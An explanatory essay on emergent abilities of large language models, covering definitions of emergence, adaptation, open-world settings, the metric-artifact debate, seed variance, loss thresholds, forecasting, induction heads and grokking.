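# Explaining the emergent capabilities of large models in open-world environments

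## What emergence, adaptation and open worlds mean

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. During training it picks up abilities that nobody programmed into it, and addition is one of the simplest. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59. The model runs two computations in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combined, they give 95. No engineer chose this method, and schools do not teach it. The component for "6 plus 9" also becomes active in academic citations, where the model must add a journal's volume number to the year before its founding to get the year of publication.

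Abilities like this raise three questions. Why do they appear as models grow, or as people adapt models to new uses? What mechanisms inside the model could produce them? And why does the structure of these models make them so hard to explain systematically, when researchers can inspect every number in them? In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theories about language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to the models' size, with trillions of adjustable numbers in the largest, and to various phenomena that are absent in small models and that no single theory covers.

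### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers. The list for one position in the text at one layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes the information within each position. Attention consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists from every hidden state, called a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head gives each position j that it may read from a score of q_i·k_j/√d, where q_i is the query at i, k_j is the key at j, and d is the number of entries in a key. It then turns the scores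 into positive weights that sum to one, averages the values with those weights, and adds the result to the hidden state at i. The weights form the head's attention pattern. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a head at the last word might put most of its weight on "Dallas". After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token.

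A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the adjustable numbers that govern all of these steps, and they stay fixed after training. Attention patterns, by contrast, change with every new text, so the same model can behave very differently on two inputs.

Pretraining sets the model's weights, which start out random. A training program runs the model on an enormous body of text and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The program does this to reduce the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The result of pretraining is a base model.

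A scaling law describes how the loss falls as developers scale up training. A common form is L(C) = E + A·C^(−α), where C is training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), E is a floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so developers can predict it without knowing whether the model will be able to add.

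### Three senses of "emergent"

People use "emergent" for three different properties, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, blames for much of the confusion in public debate. Three-digit addition is a good test for all of them.

In the loosest sense, an ability is emergent if the model learned it without anyone designing it. Programmers specify a network's structure and training algorithm, so, as CSET observes, emergence in this sense is the rule in deep learning. The definition is accurate, but it does not distinguish addition from any other ability a model learns.

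Wei and colleagues popularized a narrower sense, in which an ability must appear abruptly as models grow. They define an emergent ability as one "not present in smaller models" that larger models do have. The definition does not mention abruptness, but their graphs make clear that they meant it, since performance sits near chance up to some scale and then climbs steeply. On an arithmetic test that includes three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion. So addition is emergent in this sense too, at least when only a fully correct answer earns credit. Whether the jump lies in the model or in that way of scoring is disputed. The gap between the two model families also shows that the threshold does not depend on the ability alone. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect better training data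 to lower the threshold.

In the remaining sense, an ability is emergent if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. Addition qualifies if a forecaster has only the smaller models' scores, which are all near zero and show no trend to extend. Researchers later found smoother measures that would have predicted the jump, but only after it had happened. Guesses based on smaller models can also be badly wrong, as with Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM kept the same basic design and scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters.

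A score can be unpredictable without changing abruptly, since it may drift or dip as it rises. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that specific tasks more often lack a predictable scaling law than have one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that a definition of this kind depends on the shape of a graph and ignores what happens inside the model. If developers had trained only very large models, they would have no failures of small ones to compare with, and the same abilities would not look emergent. The objection seems right about what emergence is, and complexity scientists accordingly ask for a simpler internal mechanism that explains the ability. It is a weaker objection to using the definition to record which abilities surprised people.

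Comparing models only by size is also too narrow when people go on to adapt them. An ability may be missing from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) or from a base model, then appear later in a model of the same size. A wider definition of an emergent capability is an ability that is present in a later version of a model but absent from smaller, earlier or unadapted versions, when little about those versions suggested it would appear.

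### Four routes of adaptation

Adaptation is any step that fits a pretrained model to new uses. Two of the four routes leave the weights alone.

A user can put examples in the prompt, such as a few sentences with their translations, followed by a sentence without one, and the model continues the pattern. Its hidden states and attention patterns respond to the examples, while its weights stay the same. This now works to some extent in robots too. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reports on GEN-1.5, a robot model from the company Generalist. A person demonstrates a task once with a hand-held gripper, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in new positions. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model could almost do already.

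Developers can also surround a model with software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and memory. The scaffold runs the model over many turns, feeds results back to it and stores what may be useful later. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) reviews Minecraft agents including Voyager, which keeps a growing library of skills in the form of programs, and JARVIS-1, which keeps a memory that includes images. Such an agent can improve for as long as it plays, even though the underlying model does not change.

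Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Its usual first use is to turn a base model into an assistant, because a base model has seen few instructions paired with responses and follows instructions poorly (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Explainability for Large Language Models*).

Reinforcement learning changes the weights as well, but it needs no example of a good answer. The model produces attempts, human preferences or an automatic check such as a software test determine their scores, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers often use several routes on one model, so it is hard to tell which one produced a given ability.

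Scale and adaptation are also not independent causes, because a method that fails on a small model may work on a large one. Wei and colleagues report an experiment in which instruction fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit from smaller models of a different design, so 100 billion is not a fixed threshold.

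### Closed and open worlds

An open-world environment is a setting whose situations, goals and useful actions nobody can list before the model encounters them. A fixed benchmark is closed because someone wrote down the questions and answers in advance. Chess is also closed, even though a chess program constantly encounters positions that no one has seen before, because the rules define in advance what a position is, which moves are legal and what counts as a win.

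Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and craft with no set objective, is the standard research example. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) characterises open-world games by their large state spaces and sparse feedback. An agent may act for a long time before it gets any sign of whether it is on the right track. Tasks can also have hidden prerequisites. The benchmark *MineExplorer* (2026) discards tasks that a model could solve from remembered facts about Minecraft, then builds others in which the agent has to discover necessary intermediate steps. Advanced agents still found these tasks hard in May 2026.

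Minecraft, too, is a program with fixed rules, so openness is a matter of degree. It also depends on the agent. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) treats novelty as relative to the agent and its task, so the same change can ruin one strategy without affecting another. If a website moves its login button, an agent that relies on the button's position fails to find it, while one that reads labels still does.

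An unfamiliar home is an even more open environment. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, and it followed most of the instructions. They also had it fold shirts on a large two-armed industrial robot for which the company had collected no folding data. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert human operators who had also never folded shirts with that robot. Operators of the smaller robot that supplied most of the folding data often tilt the gripper as they approach the cloth, but on the larger robot the model grasped from straight above, which suits the bigger arms better.

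This looks like an emergent capability in an open world, but how far it goes beyond the training data is uncertain because, as Ai and colleagues concede, they can hardly establish which tasks are truly unseen in a dataset so large and varied. In their best-known demonstration, the robot loads a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person coaches it step by step. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* pointed out that the training data already included a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and placing a bottle inside.

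### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can rarely tell from behaviour alone how a model does something, so they also examine its hidden states. The basic unit is the feature, a direction in the hidden states that stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. Researchers measure how strongly a hidden state points in that direction to tell when the model represents the thing, but this does not show how the model uses it.

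A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limitations. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Patching tests whether a model uses an internal value to produce its output. Researchers copy the value from one run of the model into another and let the computation continue. If the output shifts towards that of the first run, the value has a causal influence. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied probes and patching to a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes read the count from the hidden states at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those states left the answer unchanged.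 In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but patching could flip the answer from one to two.

The gap exists in language models as well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe down into features, then removed some of them from a model that was answering true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not used to select the features, the difference shrank to about 12% against 8.5%, so the evidence is stronger for the ordering than for the size of the difference.

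Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's hidden states to see how its behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes obtaining the direction by subtracting the hidden states for one kind of text from those for its opposite, such as negative from positive. A change in behaviour shows that the direction can affect the output, but adding a large enough multiple of it might do that even if the model seldom relies on the direction in ordinary use.

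A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey and colleagues found one that a model uses to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses the intermediate step. But their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes attention patterns as given, so it can trace information between positions but can't explain why an attention head read from a particular position.

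## Why abilities seem to jump as models grow

In 2022, Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training compute for eight tasks, including addition, at which GPT-3 had shown sudden success. Each point is a separate model, and the prompts contain at most a few solved examples. The tasks have little in common. Besides arithmetic, they include unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as history and law. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with about 10^22 operations, and far better when trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

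Wei and colleagues found few compelling explanations for the shape of these curves. They suggested that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with about as many layers, and that a test of knowledge may need a model with enough parameters to store the facts. Both ideas explain why very small models fail, but not why scores stay flat for so long and then climb so steeply.

### The scoring rule

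Abilities may seem to jump because the scoring hides steady improvement. Wei and colleagues checked this on six tasks by measuring the loss on the correct answer, and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models that scored near chance. They still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

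Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, and they showed how with a short derivation. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, for example as (N/c)^(−α) for positive constants c and α. Since the loss is −ln p, the probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^(−α)), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the score is about p^k. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

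| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 0.2 |

The largest gain in per-token accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds only 11 points to the exact-match score, while the smaller gain from 0.80 to 0.98 adds 71 points. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it looks incapable. Scores from two models of very different sizes also can't show whether the rise between them was gradual. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues had access to, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

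They tested the argument on those four models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped for the longer answers, but scores improved smoothly when the same outputs were graded by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match. For arithmetic in GPT-3, this is strong evidence that the jump comes from the scoring.

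The evidence extends beyond arithmetic, but it is less direct there. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the jumps that an annotator labelled by hand appeared under two metrics. One is exact match. The other gives a multiple-choice answer 1 point if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, the count rose sharply at a certain network size.

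The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge. A model that gets every token right in half of all sums and every token wrong in the rest also has a per-token accuracy of 0.5, but its exact-match score is 50%, not the 0.1% expected under independence. The table therefore shows that a scoring rule can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. Finding out whether it did so in a particular case requires a measurement like the one on GPT-3.

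On some tasks, performance still jumps when it is measured with a different metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table as examples. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain in score by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

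Multiple-choice tests are the hardest cases for the metric objection. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that on MMLU, weak models' Brier scores improved while their accuracy stayed at 25%. Their scores got no better than 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. The weak models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting any better at picking the right one. The probability of the correct option, which is also a continuous measure, stayed flat and then began to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024)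 reports the same pattern on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Even a continuous metric may be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how multiple-choice scores are calculated. They began with the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write. On a test of school science, this tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When they compared the correct answer only with the other options, the share fell to 40%, because a model can double the probability of the right answer and still get the question wrong if the probability of one wrong option triples. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well, even with a continuous metric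 such as the Brier score.

### Luck in training

These studies all compare models of different sizes, usually with one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if researchers repeat the run. A model starts training with random weights and sees the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so changing only the seed gives another run of the same model on the same data.

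Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on addition and counting, with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, so to pass, a model had to learn a procedure that works on numbers longer than those in its training data. The models wrote their answers backwards and had markers for the position of each digit, both of which earlier work had found to help.

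At the smallest sizes, every run failed. At many of the larger sizes, the results formed two clusters, runs that mostly failed and runs that mostly succeeded, with few in between. As the models grew, more runs landed in the successful cluster.

Training only one model at each size can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A researcher with one run per size may well get two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With 200 runs per size, the researcher would see the success rate rise by about 20 points at each step. The jump between single runs reflects a real difference in performance, not an artifact of scoring, but the size at which it appears is partly luck. Zhao and colleagues got a sudden rise with some random seeds and a nearly straight line with others.

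Their measurements mostly fit this picture. The most common result jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where highly successful runs suddenly became possible. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, so their account includes a real threshold, though it is well below the size at which most runs succeed. In the counting task, single-layer models never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were, though they were nearly perfect at the lengths they were trained on.

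The same reasoning can explain scores that get worse before they get better. When Zhao and colleagues widened their counting models, average accuracy first fell and later recovered. This happened because the proportion of runs that succeeded fell and then recovered, while the successful runs themselves kept improving.

Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters, so they repeated the analysis with a continuous measure and still found both. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any token, then averaged over answers. Mistakes are rare, so averaging over all tokens would have hidden them.

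Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for their language-model experiment Zhao and colleagues started from two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They trained the smaller model 80 times on each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. With 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. The larger model had no cluster near zero at 10%.

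The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers at the 10% mixture, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text, however, had one smooth peak across the 80 runs. The clusters in the MMLU loss count against a simple version of the metric objection, in which switching to loss would make the jump disappear.

But this ability is modest. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so a score near zero means that a model failed to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mostly separate runs that learned the format from runs that didn't, though the successful runs also recovered some knowledge. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives the jumps on MMLU in general, which would make the experiment more relevant than it looks and the jumps less impressive.

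They found a cleaner split between models on a grammar task. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The practice questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The extra layers let models apply a rule consistently, but some runs learned the wrong rule.

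All of this evidence comes from small or partly reinitialised models. The 80 versions of each Qwen mixture began with the same lower layers, so they may vary less than 80 models pretrained from scratch, or in different ways. Luck might partly explain why GPT-3 learned addition at a smaller size than LaMDA, but the two models also differed in training data and design, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

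### Thresholds in loss

Parameter count is also a crude measure of how much a model has learned. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher with a quarter of the parameters. It used a similar amount of compute because it trained on more text. Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved checkpoints during training and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. At the same loss, the models had nearly the same scores, regardless of size. The scores of another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, fell on the same curves.

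On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school maths problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. The shared threshold between exams and maths problems is striking, but less so because the four benchmarks overlap. The Chinese maths problems are a translation of the English ones, and the two exams are similar.

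A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Suppose an ability appears when the loss falls below η, and the loss for a fixed amount of training text is L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α, where E is the floor and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the smallest model that has the ability:

N = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α)

With more or better text, a smaller model can reach the same loss, so the size threshold moves while η doesn't change. This explains LLaMA's result, which a fixed parameter threshold can't. The formula also shows why forecasts of the required model size are so sensitive to small changes in the gap between η and the floor. If α is 0.1, reducing that gap from 0.50 to 0.45 makes the required model about 2.9 times as large.

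However, the value 2.2 depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warn that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Model size, tokenizer, training settings and architecture (transformer or Mamba) made little difference.

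When models are compared by their loss on one shared text, the choice of text can change the conclusion. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares models pretrained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, the two groups perform the same at a given loss when the shared text is C4. When the shared text is computer code, the C4 models seem to do much better. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, whether the RedPajama models are ahead or behind depends on which of the two texts is used.

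Across repeated runs, the training losses of Zhao and colleagues' Qwen models formed a single smooth peak, but their MMLU losses formed two clusters. This suggests, but does not prove, that models with almost the same overall loss can differ in whether they have a particular ability. Du and colleagues would not have seen this, because they did not train hundreds of copies of each model. The loss threshold may describe what usually happens, while the outcome of individual runs near it may depend on chance.

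### Forecasting a jump in advance

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, the scores alone can't be used to predict when a later model will succeed. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to help predict this. A model that fails when it sees a few examples in its prompt may succeed after training on the task, and they found that fine-tuned models start to improve at a higher loss, when they are weaker overall. More fine-tuning data moves this threshold further. By measuring the shift, they could estimate where the threshold would be with almost no fine-tuning data.

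They described the score of a model with loss L as

score = b + s·max(η − L, 0)

where b is the score at chance, η is the threshold and s is the rate of improvement after it. The threshold depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples:

η(D) = k·(log D)^a + c

They fitted b, s, k, a and c to many fine-tuning runs together. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the loss at which a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

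To test it, they fitted the formulas only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's model. None of these checkpoints had meaningfully passed the threshold on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA or CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement. They then compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the actual threshold. This is a success, although they compared several formulas on the same four tasks, so the best formula's accuracy may be overstated.

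How early the forecast works depends on the task. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked using models with about a quarter of the compute of the first successful model, but on CoLA and CommonsenseQA it needed models with about half. Forecasting is far easier once models have begun to succeed, and OpenAI has predicted a larger model's performance from models with a thousandth of its compute.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming tasks. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of them. They estimated that the ability would appear once loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, which would take a model of around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. The range is wide because a small uncertainty in loss becomes a large uncertainty in model size. Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data, so the forecast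 remains untested.

It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway, or bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use. Snell and colleagues note that the forecast may work less well for agents, because agents have to combine many skills and fine-tuning on one task might not supply them.

More recent forecasts use early signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". An attention head that reads from the previous token usually forms before the model learns induction. Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random seeds and recorded when this head formed in each. The heads formed in almost exactly the same order as the runs learned induction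 (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. A forecast based only on the models' size and settings would have given the same time for all 30.

So some of the effect of chance in training is visible before the ability appears, but this early sign can be misleading. Howe also built an artificial language in which reading the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The previous-token head still formed in all ten, so the sign was a false alarm each time. A stricter signal that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

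*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar forecast on larger models. Its constants were fixed before six new models were measured, and all six results were within 25% of the forecast, with a median error of 5%. One of the six, OLMo-1B, differs in design and training data from the models used to set the constants. The paper also cites an opposing analysis by Lavie and colleagues, who concluded that the timing is inherently unpredictable in models with standard attention.

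Both forecasts concern when an ability appears during training, whereas Snell and colleagues forecast how capable a model must be before an ability appears. Both forecasts also require researchers to know the mechanism already. Nobody has identified a comparable early sign for the ability to pass a law exam.

*Small-Scale Experiments* shows that forecasts from small models also depend on careful tuning, because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Testing 4 or 16 combinations at each model size produced no reliable scaling law, but testing 256 produced an accurate one. A carelessly tuned small model may therefore look further from a threshold than a well-tuned model of the same size.

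### What each account leaves over

The metric objection explains GPT-3's arithmetic well, and probably many other jumps in exact-match scores. It does little to explain the jump on MMLU, where the probability of the right answer is itself flat before it rises. It also doesn't explain the smooth improvement per token, such as why a model gets better at adding digits.

Variation across seeds explains how identical training can produce both sudden jumps and linear improvement, and why average performance can dip as models grow. Its main weakness is the lack of evidence from large models. The loss account covers models with up to 65 billion parameters and explains why a small model trained on plenty of data can overtake a large one. But it doesn't explain why the threshold is at a loss of 2.2, or why some tasks have one while others improve from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the tasks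 with thresholds are harder. Fine-tuning can reveal roughly where a threshold lies, but it doesn't explain the cause either.

These accounts can all be partly right about the same curve. A model's loss might set its chance of learning a method, the random seed might determine whether it does, and exact-match scoring might make the difference look larger. The remaining disagreement is over whether a smooth measure of progress always underlies the jump. Researchers found one for GPT-3's addition. In the addition models of Zhao and colleagues, the chance of success was mostly smooth, but individual runs still fell into two groups when measured by a continuous loss.

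*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests testing a new claim of emergence by checking whether the jump survives a different metric, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. The first three checks need only the model's outputs. The last requires examining the model's internals, where a successful run may differ from a failed one in something as specific as whether an attention head has learned to read from the right position.

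## How new attention patterns make a capability appear during training

Some tasks are impossible for a model until it learns which part of a text to attend to, and easy afterwards, so the model can gain an ability quite suddenly during training. Researchers first worked this out for induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared once.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text ends with "cat 7 dog 4 cat". The natural continuation is "7", although nothing in the training data links cats with that number. Two attention heads in different layers can together produce the "7".

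| Position | Token | What the first head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | – |
| 2 | 7 | previous token: cat |
| 3 | dog | previous token: 7 |
| 4 | 4 | previous token: dog |
| 5 | cat | previous token: 4 |

At every position, the first head reads from the previous position and adds the result to the hidden state. The hidden state at position 2 then contains both its own token, "7", and the token before it, "cat". At position 5, the second head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches the key of any position whose previous token was "cat". Only position 2 has such a key, so nearly all of the head's attention goes there. The head copies "7" from that position, making it more probable as the next token.

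An ordinary transformer needs two layers for this. The token at position 2 has nothing in common with "cat", so the second head can find it only after an earlier layer has recorded there that the previous token was "cat". In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced the mechanism to three adjustable numbers in a simplified transformer. The first makes each position read from the previous position, the second matches the query to that record, and the third outputs the result. When the researchers froze everything else, the induction head formed as before, but slightly sooner.

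*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provides the main historical evidence. The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference shows how much the model gains from earlier text. It was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the later token about 1.5 times as much probability as the earlier one. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

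The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* illustrates the change in behaviour. After the window, models were better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", which had appeared earlier in the passage. But they were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before.

Induction heads and the ability to use earlier text could appear together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this shows that a finished model needs the heads, but not that their formation caused the ability to develop. Olsson and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment by letting each key blend the current token with the previous one, so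 that a single layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. For their largest models, they had no removal experiments and few checkpoints, and they called that evidence correlational.

The abruptness does not seem to come from a burst of special training text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept forming even when 95% of the examples in the critical window were masked. The heads that form first often do not remain induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each. All three had induction heads within roughly the first 2% of training, but only about a third of the heads in the early and final sets combined were in both. In one model,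 the two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end of training.

### Hidden progress before a jump

A jump in performance can also come long after the change that makes it possible. This happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right, but it failed on the remaining pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

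The trained model adds numbers as angles on a circle, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For numbers a and b and a possible answer c, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. The cosine is 1 when c is correct. A single cosine can't pick out the answer reliably, since with k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The model therefore adds up the cosines for five values of k, and the total is highest at the right answer. When the researchers removed everything else from the output, the loss fell by 70%, which is good evidence that they had found the real method.

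Knowing the method let them track its development with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump. They measured the loss when the model could use only the five cosines, and the loss on the training pairs when it could use everything except them. The model spent the first 1,400 passes memorising. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary losses stayed flat while the circular method gradually took over. The model then discarded what it had memorised, and its score on new pairs jumped. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove the process because the circular method works with smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the model never grokked.

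Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures depend on knowing which five cosines the finished model uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) later explained how a network's random starting weights determine which cosines it ends up using.

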